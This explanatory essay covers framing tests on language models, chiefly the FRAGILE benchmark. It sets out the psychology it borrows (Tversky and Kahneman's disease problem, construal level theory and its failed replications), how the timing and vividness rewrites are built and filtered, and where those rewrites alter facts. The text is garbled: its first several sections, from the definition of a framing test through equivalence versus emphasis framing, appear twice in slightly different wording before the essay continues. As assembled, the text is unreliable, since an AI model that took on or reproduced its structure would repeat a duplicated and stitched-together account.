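# Testing whether language models' choices change when options are reworded for vividness or timing

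## What a framing test asks, and the psychology it borrows

A framing test checks whether a decision-maker chooses differently when the options are reworded but the facts stay the same. Psychologists have run such tests on people for more than four decades, and researchers now run them on language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots. The results matter in practice because a model that helps sort patients or weigh a legal case should give the same answer to two accounts of the same facts.

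Suppose a model moderates an online forum and must decide what to do about a post with a harmful ideology. In the base version, the original wording, it can "censor the post" or leave it up. In the framed version, the first option reads "hit censor, stopping it from spreading" and the second is unchanged. That rewording comes from FRAGILE, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) that *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced to measure how much models react to framing.

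If the model leaves the post up in the base version and censors it in the framed one, it has flipped. A flip suggests a framing effect, which is a change of choice caused by how the options are described rather than by what they are. It doesn't prove one, because the model may have treated "stopping it from spreading" as new information that censorship works, or its answers may vary even when the text is identical.

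### The disease problem

The best-known framing effect in people comes from an experiment on students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked them to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programs. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most of the group (72%) chose the first.

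A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes restated as deaths. The certain program meant that 400 people would die, while the gamble offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain program.

Saving 200 of 600 people and losing 400 of them are the same outcome. The gamble is also the same in both versions, and it saves an average of 200 people (a third of 600), so both programs save the same number on average in either wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in university faculty and in physicians.

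Their explanation is prospect theory, on which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. Write v(x) for how good it feels to save x people, with v(0) = 0. The certain program is worth v(200) and the gamble roughly a third of v(600). Because the curve flattens as x grows, v(200) is more than a third of v(600), and certainty wins. Talk of deaths moves the reference point, so that every outcome now counts as a loss. The curve flattens for losses as well: 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and the gamble looks better. (The full theory also replaces probabilities with "decision weights", which shrink moderate and high probabilities. Here that pushes in the same direction.)

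The students broke the principle of description invariance, which holds that equivalent descriptions of a decision should get the same choice. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) list invariance among the criteria of rational choice. In the 1981 paper, they compare a change of frame to a change of viewpoint. Two mountains may look different from another valley, but a person with good eyesight should still judge the same one to be taller.

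Invariance matters because people whose choices depend on how options are described can end up with something they would reject if they saw it plainly. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems shows this. They offered 150 people two choices at once, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss, which 73% chose, add up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss, which only 3% chose, add up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw these totals written out, all of them picked the better pair.

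In the disease problem, different people read the two versions. If the two groups were alike, the 50-point gap means that at least half of the respondents would have chosen differently under the other wording, but nobody can tell which ones. With a language model, a researcher can present both versions to the same model in separate conversations, so that it can't see its earlier answer and stay consistent with it, and then count the individual decisions that change.

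### Equivalent wording and shifted emphasis

Not every reworded option means the same thing as the original. The political scientist James Druckman distinguished equivalence framing, in which the two descriptions are logically interchangeable (as when 200 rescues are restated as 400 deaths), from emphasis framing, in which they direct attention to different considerations, each of which may be relevant.

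The disease problem is an example of equivalence framing, because anyone who knows that 600 people are at risk can get from one wording to the other by subtraction. A reader can't get from "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading" without also assuming that removal works and that nobody has copied the post elsewhere. Most readers probably assume something like this, which is why the rewording seems harmless, but the framed version states a consequence that the base version leaves them to infer.

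Timing works similarly. FRAGILE's timed versions attach phrases such as "right now" to one option and "in the long run" to the other. These phrases draw attention to different periods, and a reader may reasonably take them as information about when the effects arrive. The benchmark also has a set of reworded scenarios that plainly shift the emphasis, describing the same post as either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate".

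Description invariance is a reasonable requirement only if the two descriptions are equivalent. If they carry exactly the same information, a chooser with a firm preference has no good reason to reverse it. But a difference in emphasis may be a clue to what the writer knows or thinks important, and a sensible reader might act on it. Hwang and colleagues cite the disease problem as their precedent and describe their paired texts as factually equivalent. I think that claim should be checked item by item.

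## What a framing test asks, and the psychology it borrows

A framing test checks whether a decision-maker chooses differently when the options are reworded but the facts stay the same. Psychologists have run such tests on people for more than four decades, and researchers now run them on language models, the programs behind chatbots. The results matter in practice because a model that helps to sort patients or weigh a legal case should give the same answer to two descriptions of the same facts.

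Suppose a model moderates an online forum and must decide what to do about a post with a harmful ideology. In the original wording, called the base version, it can "censor the post" or leave it up. In the framed version, the first option becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading", and the second is unchanged. The rewording comes from FRAGILE, a benchmark that tests framing sensitivity, which Hwang, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Framing Matters* (2026).

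If the model leaves the post up in the base version and censors it in the framed one, it has flipped. A flip suggests a framing effect, which is a change of choice caused by how the options are described rather than what they are. It doesn't prove one, because the model may have interpreted "stopping it from spreading" as evidence that censorship works, or it may be so undecided that it would have answered differently if given the same text again.

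### The disease problem

The best-known framing effect in people comes from an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between two programs. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program.

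A second group of 155 read the same story, but the options were described in terms of deaths. Under the certain program, 400 people would die, while the gamble offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain program.

Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400 of them. The gamble is also the same in both versions, and it saves 200 people on average (a third of 600), so the two programs have the same average number of survivors under either wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in university faculty and physicians.

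Their explanation is prospect theory, on which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. Write v(x) for how good it feels to save x people, with v(0) = 0. The certain program is worth v(200) and the gamble roughly a third of v(600). Because the curve flattens as x grows, v(200) is more than a third of v(600), and certainty wins. Talk of deaths moves the reference point, so that the outcomes now count as losses. The curve flattens for losses as well: 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and the gamble looks better. (The full theory also replaces probabilities with "decision weights", which shrink moderate and high probabilities. Here that pushes in the same direction.)

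The students violated description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a decision should lead to the same choice. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) list invariance as a criterion of rational choice. In 1981 they had compared a change of frame to a change of viewpoint. Two mountains may look different from another valley, but an accurate observer should not conclude that the shorter one is now taller.

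Invariance matters because a chooser who is swayed by how options are described can end up with a combination they would reject if they saw the combined result. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems shows this. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common pair, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whatever happens. All 86 people in another group, who saw the combined odds and amounts, picked the better pair.

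In the disease problem, different people read the two versions. If the two groups were alike, the 50-point gap means that at least half of the respondents would have chosen differently under the other wording, but nobody can tell which ones. With a model, a researcher can present both versions in separate conversations, so that the first answer can't influence the second, then see which decisions change and count them.

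### Equivalent wording and shifted emphasis

A reworded option is not always equivalent to the original. The political scientist James Druckman distinguished equivalence framing from emphasis framing. In equivalence framing, the two descriptions are logically interchangeable, as with 200 rescues and 400 deaths. In emphasis framing, they direct attention to different considerations, each of which may be relevant.

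The disease problem is an example of equivalence framing, because anyone who knows that 600 people are at risk can derive one wording from the other by subtraction. Readers can't derive "hit censor, stopping it from spreading" from "censor the post" without also believing that removal works and that nobody has copied the post elsewhere. Most readers probably assume something like this, which is why the rewording seems harmless, but the framed version states a consequence that the base version leaves them to infer.

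Timing works in a similar way. FRAGILE's timed versions attach phrases such as "right now" to one option and "in the long run" to the other. A reader may reasonably take these as information about when the effects occur. The shift in emphasis is plain in another set of the benchmark's reworded scenarios, which describe the same post as either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate".

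Description invariance is a compelling standard only when the descriptions are equivalent. If two texts carry exactly the same information, a chooser with a firm preference has no good reason to reverse it. If they differ in emphasis, a sensible reader might choose differently, because the emphasis may be a clue to what the writer knows or thinks important. Hwang and colleagues cite the disease problem as a precedent and describe their paired texts as factually equivalent, but the precedent doesn't establish that equivalence, which has to be checked for each item. A choice that reverses when the emphasis shifts is still worth knowing about, especially where the person who writes up the case has a stake in the outcome, but it is a less serious fault than self-contradiction.

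### Near and far in time

For the timing dimension, Hwang and colleagues draw on a study of health warnings. In *When a Day Means More than a Year*, Sucharita Chandran and Geeta Menon (2004) compared warnings that described a health risk in terms of "every day" with warnings that used "every year". The daily wording made the risk seem nearer and more concrete, and people judged themselves to be in more danger. This finding concerns how large a risk seems rather than how people choose between two options.

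The broader idea behind such results is construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. According to the theory, people picture distant things abstractly and near things in detail. For example, a guest thinks of love and well-dressed people a year before a friend's wedding, but by the day before is thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The theory predicts that distance in space, social distance and improbability have the same effect as distance in time, and that these changes in how people picture things affect their judgments and behaviour.

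Liberman and Trope tested the first step of this in 1998 with 32 people. Participants imagined doing 19 everyday things either tomorrow or next year, and picked one of two descriptions for each. Locking a door could be described concretely as "putting a key in the lock" or abstractly as "securing the house". The next-year group picked more of the abstract descriptions. The effect size was d = 0.92, meaning that the group averages were almost one standard deviation apart, though with so few people the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.66.

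A later replication found a much smaller effect. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment as part of a project with 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants, of whom 2,941 took the tomorrow-or-next-year version. The next-year group chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and the tomorrow group chose 9.09, a difference of d = 0.08 with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.003 to 0.16). The effects of spatial distance and improbability were indistinguishable from zero. Social distance had an effect opposite to the predicted direction, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for abstract descriptions tending to sound nicer.

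An effect of 0.08 is also far too small for the earlier studies to have found reliably. Calderon and colleagues calculate that a study would need 4,927 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but the median earlier study had 70.

Defenders of the theory replied in the commentary *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, which cites problems including inattentive participants, poor translations and weak manipulations. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study that both show an effect of temporal distance. About a fifth of the people in the timing experiment failed a comprehension question, but the estimate stayed at 0.08 without them (the interval then just included zero). The replication team also found no sign that the effect varied with language. The complaint about manipulation checks looks stronger, because participants rated the distance wording from an experiment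 they had not taken part in.

Other replications agree with the large one. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at a 2025 conference, repeated 20 published studies with 6,513 people in total, and 19 failed to replicate. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, which is closer to the moral dilemmas researchers give to models, reports no systematic effect of temporal distance on how harshly or kindly people judge an act. If timing changes how abstractly people think, the effect is probably much smaller than psychologists expected from the early studies.

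The large replication examined whether distance makes people think more abstractly. A framing test on a model measures whether wording changes the choice, whether or not abstraction is the cause, so any changes it finds still count even if the theory is wrong. But the replication removes a good reason to expect timing words to push choices in one direction, or by any particular amount.

### Vividness

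Vividness is how concrete, immediate and scene-like a description is. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in their 1982 paper *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* and found only weak evidence that vivid information influences judgment more than dull information, even though the effect seems obvious and lawyers and charities act as though it exists.

FRAGILE's vividness dimension also relies on construal level theory, which links nearness to concreteness, so the failed replications weaken its theoretical basis too. Based on the human evidence, we should expect a small effect at most.

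It is also hard to tell what causes a vividness effect, because vivid descriptions tend to be longer than plain ones and often carry more emotion or an extra reason for acting. "Hit censor, stopping it from spreading" has twice as many words as "censor the post", and four of its six words describe a benefit. If a model chooses the vivid option more often, the imagery may have played no part.

### How a language model makes a choice

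People in these experiments gave one answer each, whereas a language model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next in a text. If the text ends by asking for option A or option B, the model might give A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. The software then draws an answer at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier answer. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the final probabilities then depend on that reasoning, which is itself produced by random draws.

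A model can choose differently when given the same prompt twice. Hwang and colleagues therefore sample each decision repeatedly to get a distribution over A and B, then count the majority answer as the model's choice.

A majority vote helps a great deal when the model clearly favors one option, but hardly at all when it doesn't. For example, with five samples per round, two rounds on identical text will produce opposite majorities less than 2% of the time if the model chooses A with probability 0.9, but about half the time if that probability is 0.52. A single flip on a decision that close is very poor evidence that the wording had any effect.

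## How the paired option texts are written

How much we can learn about framing from a flip depends heavily on how the paired texts were written. For FRAGILE, Hwang and colleagues collected 24,070 decisions from existing datasets, had language models reword them, had another model grade the results, and asked three people to check the grading.

### The base decisions

Almost two-thirds of the decisions (15,736) come from RoleConflictBench, a dataset of situations in which one person's duties conflict. In one, a judge is instructing a jury when a clerk brings news that the Supreme Court has just overturned the precedent behind those instructions. Another 6,725 come from Super-SCOTUS, a dataset of real US Supreme Court cases, and ask the model to rule for either the petitioner (who brought the case to the Court) or the respondent. Two collections, GGB and UniBench, supply 1,156 moral dilemmas.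 The remaining 453 decisions are about medical triage, where the model must say which patients to treat first when resources are short.

Triage makes up less than 2% of the total, so it would barely affect a plain average over all the decisions. The benchmark includes every decision twice, once with the options in each order, for a total of 48,140 items.

The triage decisions come from two datasets, and neither suits every kind of framing. One, called TRIAGE, draws on training materials for emergency workers and has no story to retell, so Hwang and colleagues left it out of the dimension that rewrites the story. The other, the Medical Triage Alignment Dataset, has options too short to reword, so they left it out of the timing and vividness dimensions. (Their results for two commercial models nevertheless include a vividness score for it.)

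Some sources, including GGB and Super-SCOTUS, describe a problem without offering two options. For these, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote a candidate version of the decision, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the better one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also one of the three models that FRAGILE mainly tests, so it answers some questions whose wording it helped select. It's hard to guess whether this makes its choices more or less stable, but using a judge that wasn't being tested would have avoided the problem.

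The following decision isn't in FRAGILE, but it would fit. Suppose a source contains only this scenario: "A flood has damaged a block of flats where 40 families lived and a market hall where 40 shopkeepers traded. The council can pay to repair only one of them." One model might propose the options "help the families" and "help the shopkeepers". The other might write a fuller pair:

- Repair the flats, restoring housing for the 40 families but losing the shopkeepers' trust.
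- Repair the market hall, restoring income for the 40 shopkeepers but losing the families' trust.

The judge might prefer the fuller pair, whose options mention restored housing, restored income and lost trust. Each is a consequence type, meaning a kind of outcome an option brings about, regardless of when it happens.

### Changing the timing

The timing instructions let the writing model change when a consequence occurs but not its type. A short-term version should focus on effects within days or weeks, using phrases such as "immediately", "right now", "this week" and "in the coming days". A long-term version should focus on effects that build up or last over months or years, using phrases such as "in the long run", "eventually", "over time" and "years from now".

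Both versions must keep the same people and areas of life as the original and add no new facts or entities. The long-term instructions also forbid mentioning broader social or abstract effects, presumably because descriptions of the distant future tend to include them.

A short-term version of the first flood option could read "Repair the flats, restoring housing for the 40 families in the coming days but immediately losing the shopkeepers' trust." It could not include the children being back at school this week, because schooling is a new type of consequence. A long-term version could have the housing restored "over time", but it could not include a stronger community for generations to come.

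### Changing the vividness

To make an option highly vivid, the writing model must rewrite it as an action scene, with dynamic verbs in the present or progressive tense and concrete, physical phrasing. It must keep the original's core people, things and actions, and it can't replace a key term with a generic one, so "the 40 families" can't become "people in need". It can't use words about deciding, such as "choose" or "the option is". It also can't add new events, consequences, reasons or persuasion, or any mechanism that the original doesn't imply.

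Under these rules, the flats option might become "Hammer the flats back into shape, opening the doors to the 40 families as the shopkeepers' trust drains away." Adding children cheering on the doorstep would introduce a new event.

The instructions for low vividness ask instead for a detached, policy-like description in static sentences. They prohibit sensory imagery, words that suggest immediacy, and action verbs such as "go", "move", "take" and "help". They also prohibit replacing the original's key terms with policy abstractions, so the model has to sound like a policy document without using its vocabulary. A version that follows these instructions might read "Repair of the flats, with restored housing for the 40 families and a loss of the shopkeepers' trust."

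Hwang and colleagues judged their low-vividness texts indistinguishable from the base wording, so they used the unchanged option instead. Their vividness test therefore compares a vivid option with an ordinary one, which is a weaker contrast than vivid against dull.

### Retelling the scenario

The third dimension, value-tinted narration, rewrites the scenario to emphasise a value that favours one option, while leaving the options unchanged. The ten values, which include security, benevolence and achievement, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. A model first lists perspectives from which each option looks defensible and matches each perspective to one value. It then retells the scenario from one of those perspectives at roughly the original length, without naming the value, recommending an option or adding facts. Three models from different companies (gpt-5.4-nano, gemini-3.1-flash-lite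 and deepseek-v3) share the work so that no single model's bias affects all the texts. A retelling of the flood that emphasises security might begin "Forty families have lost the safety of their homes to a flood, which also damaged a market hall where 40 shopkeepers traded."

### Which option gets which wording

The model under test first answers the base version, and its answer determines how each option is reworded. In the timing test, the option it rejected gets short-term wording and the option it chose gets long-term wording. In the vividness test, the rejected option gets vivid wording and the chosen option stays unchanged. In value-tinted narration, the retold scenario leans towards the rejected option.

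If a model first chooses to repair the market hall, it would later see these options:

| Version | Flats (rejected at first) | Market hall (chosen at first) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Repair the flats, restoring housing for the 40 families but losing the shopkeepers' trust. | Repair the market hall, restoring income for the 40 shopkeepers but losing the families' trust. |
| Timing | Repair the flats, restoring housing for the 40 families in the coming days but immediately losing the shopkeepers' trust. | Repair the market hall, restoring income for the 40 shopkeepers over time but eventually losing the families' trust. |
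| Vividness | Hammer the flats back into shape, opening the doors to the 40 families as the shopkeepers' trust drains away. | Repair the market hall, restoring income for the 40 shopkeepers but losing the families' trust. |

A model that first chose the flats would see the market hall in the short-term or vivid wording, so two models can face different framed versions of the same decision. The benchmark seems to include texts for both cases. Its quality statistics cover 190,104 timed texts and 95,272 vivid ones, or about four timed and two vivid texts for each of the 48,140 items. One would expect these counts if a model had written two timed versions and one vivid version of each option in advance.

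Hwang and colleagues chose this assignment so that every framed version would push the model away from its first answer, making the test of consistency as hard as possible. This finds flips efficiently but misses framing effects in the opposite direction. If a model strongly prefers options described as paying off "in the long run", the test will record it as stable, because the long-term wording always goes to the option the model has already chosen and only reinforces that choice.

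This way of assigning frames also makes one of the reported findings less impressive. *FRAGILE*, a version of the work for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports in its abstract that flips consistently follow the framing's intended direction. If that version assigned frames in the same way, this result was almost guaranteed, because every frame is designed to favour the option the model did not choose at first, and when there are only two options, a model that changes its choice must move to that one.

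Giving the short-term wording to the rejected option makes sense if nearer consequences make an option more attractive, but the instructions bring forward its harms as well as its benefits. In the flood example, the flats option restores housing within days but also loses the shopkeepers' trust immediately. If an option's description is mostly about harm, the short-term wording might make the model less likely to choose it, and the framed version would then reinforce the model's first choice.

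A reversed run would address much of this. It would give the long-term wording to the rejected option and the short-term wording to the chosen one, then compare the flip rate with the original run's. If models favour whatever sounds nearer, they should flip more often in the original run. Because the timing test rewords both options at once, it would also take a run that rewords only one of them to tell whether the model favours the near option or avoids the distant one.

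### The quality filter

Each rewrite then goes to gpt-4.1-mini, which scores it from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Structural integrity is whether the text preserves the original facts. The pass mark is 3.
- Framing salience is how clearly the intended framing comes through. The pass mark is 2.
- Framing purity is whether the text directs attention without arguing for an option. The pass mark is 3.
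- Naturalness is whether the text reads fluently. The pass mark is 2.

If a text fails on any of them, a different model tries again, and a second failure removes the text from the benchmark.

These pass marks are lenient. Under the scoring guide, a text gets 3 for integrity if it adds or removes one or two peripheral details, and 3 for purity if it contains one clear instance of advocacy, so "Repair the flats right now, which is the right thing to do" could pass. Few texts seem to have passed only because of this leniency, since the average scores range from 4.28 to 4.99. The integrity averages are 4.95 for timing, 4.92 for vividness and 4.44 for value-tinted narration.

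But the judge's instructions make high integrity scores easy to get. The judge must treat changes in timing and added imagery as framing rather than factual changes, and penalise only invented or omitted facts. Under that rule, the short-term flats option should score 5, even if a reader takes "in the coming days" as a factual claim about the speed of the repairs. The average scores therefore don't show whether the rewrites preserve the facts in the ordinary sense.

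To check the judge, three graduate-level researchers with backgrounds in linguistics and discourse analysis scored rewrites on the same criteria. Hwang and colleagues compared the researchers' average scores with the model's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two scorers rank the texts identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for naturalness, 0.77 for salience, 0.75 for purity and 0.62 for integrity. The agreement is respectable, but it is weakest on integrity, which is whether the rewrite keeps the facts and is the most important criterion for a framing test.

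The model's scores also differed from the human averages by only about a quarter of a point, but a small difference is easy to achieve when nearly all the scores are high. On integrity, the annotators' averages were 4.72 for timing, 4.76 for vividness and 4.51 for value-tinted narration. Giving every text a 5 would have missed those scores by 0.28, 0.24 and 0.49 on average, or about 0.34 overall if the annotators rated equal numbers of each kind, compared with 0.24 for the model. Since the annotators worked from the same criteria, their agreement can't show that the criteria count the right things as facts.

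### Where the paper contradicts itself

The paper gives conflicting instructions for rebuilding FRAGILE. The most serious conflict is over what changes in the framed version. The main text and the rewriting instructions both describe rewording the options for timing and vividness. But an appendix on assembling the prompts describes adding all three kinds of framing before or after the scenario and leaving the list of options unchanged.

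The two accounts describe different experiments. On the second account, a model deciding about the flood would see the two base options unchanged, plus a remark near the scenario about what might happen in the coming days. It could ignore the remark and still read a neutral description of each option. On the first account, the model sees no neutral description of a reworded option.

For timing, the first account is probably correct, because the paper's sample rewrite is plainly an option, with a community's "immediate needs" changed to "enduring needs". The vividness sample is harder to classify because it rewrites the judge's situation with the jury, and the benchmark sometimes uses such details as the scenario and sometimes as the description of an option.

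The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which model wrote the reworded options. One passage credits the timing and vividness rewrites to gpt-5.4-nano, while another says Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated the framing texts at a temperature of 0.1. If the Qwen model wrote them, then one of the three main test subjects was choosing between options it had worded itself, and its results may not be comparable with those of the other two.

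A third conflict affects which rewrites the benchmark keeps when several pass the filter. One rule selects the text with the highest salience, while another selects the one with the highest total for integrity, salience and purity. Suppose one rewrite scores 3 for integrity, 5 for salience and 4 for purity, and another scores 5, 4 and 5. The first rule keeps the first rewrite for its salience, but the second rule keeps the other because its total is 14 rather than 12. Across thousands of decisions, the first rule could make the rewording influence models' choices noticeably more.

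The paper also has smaller discrepancies: it refers to three filter criteria but lists four, and it gives the number of value perspectives per option as three to five in one place and two or three in another. If a replication found different flip rates, these discrepancies would make it impossible to be sure that it had run the same test, though they don't show that the texts are bad.

### Matching length and structure

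Only the instructions for value-tinted narration ask for a text of about the same length as the original. Those for timing and vividness set no length. In the flood example, the vivid rewording lengthens the flats option from 14 words to 19, while the market hall option stays at 15. Length is therefore confounded with imagery in this example, as it is in the example of the censored post.

Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, took more care over the length of their texts. They tested whether language models share human illusions about duration, so they asked which of two events felt longer rather than which option to choose. In both passages of one pair, a man called Andrew notices a flickering reflection in a puddle. He is casually checking his email in one and working on an urgent project in the other.

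Bao and Srikumar began with templates, which are passages with blanks for names, activities and events. They filled the blanks at random to make 2,000 pairs for each of five illusions. The model Qwen3-32B then paraphrased each pair three times, with instructions to match the two passages' word counts as closely as it could without losing fluency. Bao and Srikumar discarded a pair if every paraphrased passage differed from its source by more than seven words. For each remaining pair, they kept the paraphrase whose two passages were closest in length. This left 6,684 of the 10,000 pairs, with a median difference of two words between the passages.

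The procedure kept about 95% of the short items but only 39% of the long ones, because long passages tend to change more when paraphrased. A benchmark built this way may therefore provide little evidence about models' behaviour on long and complicated cases, such as those that come before the Supreme Court.

Bao and Srikumar also checked the paired passages for differences other than length. For 250 pairs they had edited by hand, they measured 15 features of each passage, including how common, concrete and emotional its words were and how complex its sentences were. Accounting for all 15 changed the models' rate of choosing the predicted passage by at most 0.06. In a separate check, they had a model remove words that revealed the manipulation, such as those about novelty or familiarity. Most of the effects remained, though the familiarity effect shrank and the effect of busy versus empty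 stretches of time changed considerably.

FRAGILE could borrow these checks but not the whole design, because the two passages in a pair from Bao and Srikumar often describe different events. In one pair, a woman boils water in one passage and assembles a complex bookshelf for the first time in the other. That works for testing which event felt longer, but a framing test also needs the facts to stay the same.

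A better vividness test would keep FRAGILE's ban on new consequences and also match the lengths of the options. In the flood example, the writer could pad the unchanged option with neutral words: "Carry out repairs to the market hall, restoring an income for the 40 shopkeepers but losing the families' trust." Both options would then have 19 words, and only one would be vivid.

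## When a rewording changes the consequences and not only the framing

FRAGILE allows a rewording to move a consequence nearer or further away in time, as long as the type of consequence stays the same. The timing test measures framing only if changing the timing does not change the facts.

### The case for the rule

Many effects start soon and then last. Repairing the flooded flats would give 40 families somewhere to live shortly after the work ends, and would still house people ten years later. The base version of that decision gives no dates, so one writer might mention the first few weeks and another the next decade, and both would describe the same repair accurately. If a chooser picks the flats after reading one account and the market hall after reading the other, the most likely reason is emphasis framing, meaning that the accounts drew attention to different parts of the same future.

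The ban on new consequence types is also useful because, without it, a long-term version could add a benefit such as a revived local economy, and a model could then reasonably change its choice.

This defence works better for some of the permitted phrases than for others. "In the long run" can describe an effect that has already begun, but "eventually" and "years from now" suggest that nothing will happen soon. A family that expects to have a home eventually would need to look for somewhere else to live in the meantime.

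Hwang and colleagues require the reworded option to keep every consequence in the original, but this rule can also lead the writing model to change when a consequence happens. The easiest way to stress an option's near effects is to leave out the distant ones. Since the rule forbids that, the model has to make all the consequences sound near or all of them sound distant. It can do this accurately for housing, which lasts, but for something that happens at a single moment, such as a payment or a court ruling, it can do so only by moving the date.

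### Timing is a fact

People usually have good reasons to care when something happens. Economists express this with a yearly discount rate r, so that a benefit B arriving in t years is worth B/(1 + r)^t today. At a rate of 10%, a benefit of 100 is worth about 91 today if it arrives in a year and about 62 if it arrives in five years.

Suppose a chooser discounts future benefits at 10% a year and values the repaired flats at 100 and the repaired market hall at 105. With no dates given, it picks the market hall. FRAGILE then rewords the options so that the flats are repaired within days and the market hall "over time". If the chooser takes "over time" to mean a year, the market hall is now worth about 95, and the flats are the better choice. If the wording is "years from now" and the chooser takes it to mean five years, the market hall would need an undiscounted value of more than 161 to stay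 ahead. FRAGILE would record a flip in either case, even though the chooser's values stayed the same and the described outcomes changed.

Delay usually matters even if some philosophers are right that it is irrational to care less about a benefit merely because it comes later, so their view doesn't justify the rule. Money received early can earn interest, and a promise about the distant future may not be kept. In the flood example, a repair that comes a year later leaves 40 families without their homes for another year, which is worse even without a discount rate.

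The benchmark's quality filter could not catch this problem, because its instructions told the judge to treat shifts in timing as framing. Comparing the results with a paraphrase baseline doesn't help either, since an ordinary paraphrase doesn't change the timing. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of how a question's phrasing affects a model's answer, defines a framing effect more strictly, as a change in response when the evidence and the fact it determines both stay fixed. A rewording that changes a date doesn't meet this definition, because the date is part of the evidence.

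### The paper's own examples

Hwang and colleagues print one sample rewrite for each kind of framing, and each sample has a perfect quality score of 20 out of 20. The timing sample concerns how a politician should spend public money. In the base version, the option funds the community's "immediate needs", with food, shelter, healthcare and rebuilt infrastructure as examples. It may maintain public trust and may damage relations with major campaign donors. The long-term version makes these changes:

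- The "allocation of funds" becomes a "long-term allocation of funds", which sounds like a standing commitment instead of a single decision about this year's money.
- The "immediate needs" become "enduring needs".
- The rebuilding of infrastructure now happens "over time".
- The option was "potentially maintaining public trust", and now it "could eventually help maintain" that trust. This moves the benefit and also weakens it, because helping to maintain something is less than maintaining it.
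- The risk to relations with donors moves to "the future".

The two options could pay for different things, delivered to different people, even though both mention food, shelter and healthcare. Shelter for an immediate need may be a tent, while shelter for an enduring need is more likely to be a house. The argument from undated options doesn't apply here, because the base version already specifies a time and the rewrite replaces it with its opposite.

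The censorship example has a different fault, because "stopping it from spreading" implies that the removal will work. Suppose a model values stopping the spread at 10 and the freedom of expression lost by censoring anyone at 6, and thinks removal has a 50% chance of stopping the spread. Censoring is then worth 5 − 6 = −1, so the model should leave the post up. If the wording makes success certain, censoring is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the model should censor. The vividness instructions prohibit new consequences, so this example seems to break the benchmark's rule. "Hit censor, wiping the post off the page" would have been about as vivid without adding any consequence beyond those of censoring a post.

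In the vividness sample, a clerk interrupts a judge who is giving jury instructions. Some of the changes are harmless, such as "hands you an alert" becoming "snaps an alert into your hands", which is more vivid but adds no information. But "You must stop immediately" becomes "You halt right there, mid-sentence", which turns a duty the judge may or may not fulfil into something the judge has already done. Neither sentence implies the other, because people often fail to do what they must and often do things they had no duty to do. The dataset is about conflicting duties, and the model has to decide which duty to put first. If the judge has already halted, part of that decision has been made. "You must stop dead" would have kept the duty and still sounded urgent. The judge's general obligation also changes slightly, from staying "updated" on changes in the law to staying "sharp" on them.

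The remaining sample, for value-tinted narration, retells a dilemma about sacrificing a child to prevent a disaster that might end human civilisation. The base version says that the sacrifice would certainly work, but not that it is the only thing that would. The retelling calls it "the one action that will prevent" the disaster and a "singular, guaranteed path". This rules out any other way to prevent the disaster, and whether another way exists is about the most important fact in a dilemma of this kind.

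All three samples with perfect scores change a fact that could reasonably affect the choice. Papers normally print examples that show their method working well, so this suggests that the filter often lets such changes through. But three samples are too few to show how common the fault is among the more than 700,000 rewrites that the benchmark's quality statistics cover.

### When "immediate" is a medical category

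The timing test's triage decisions all come from *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024), which uses 87 patient descriptions from the training materials for START and JumpSTART, two systems for sorting casualties after a disaster. A model has to assign each patient to one of four categories, and the training materials supply the right answer. Two of the categories are called "immediate" and "delayed".

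"Immediate" and "delayed" are clinical terms. An immediate patient needs care within 60 minutes to survive. A delayed patient has serious injuries that are unlikely to get much worse for several hours. One of the immediate patients is a 44-year-old man who is bleeding heavily from a neck wound and can't follow simple commands. One of the delayed patients is a 19-year-old man with a deformed ankle who is talking and has a good pulse behind the ankle.

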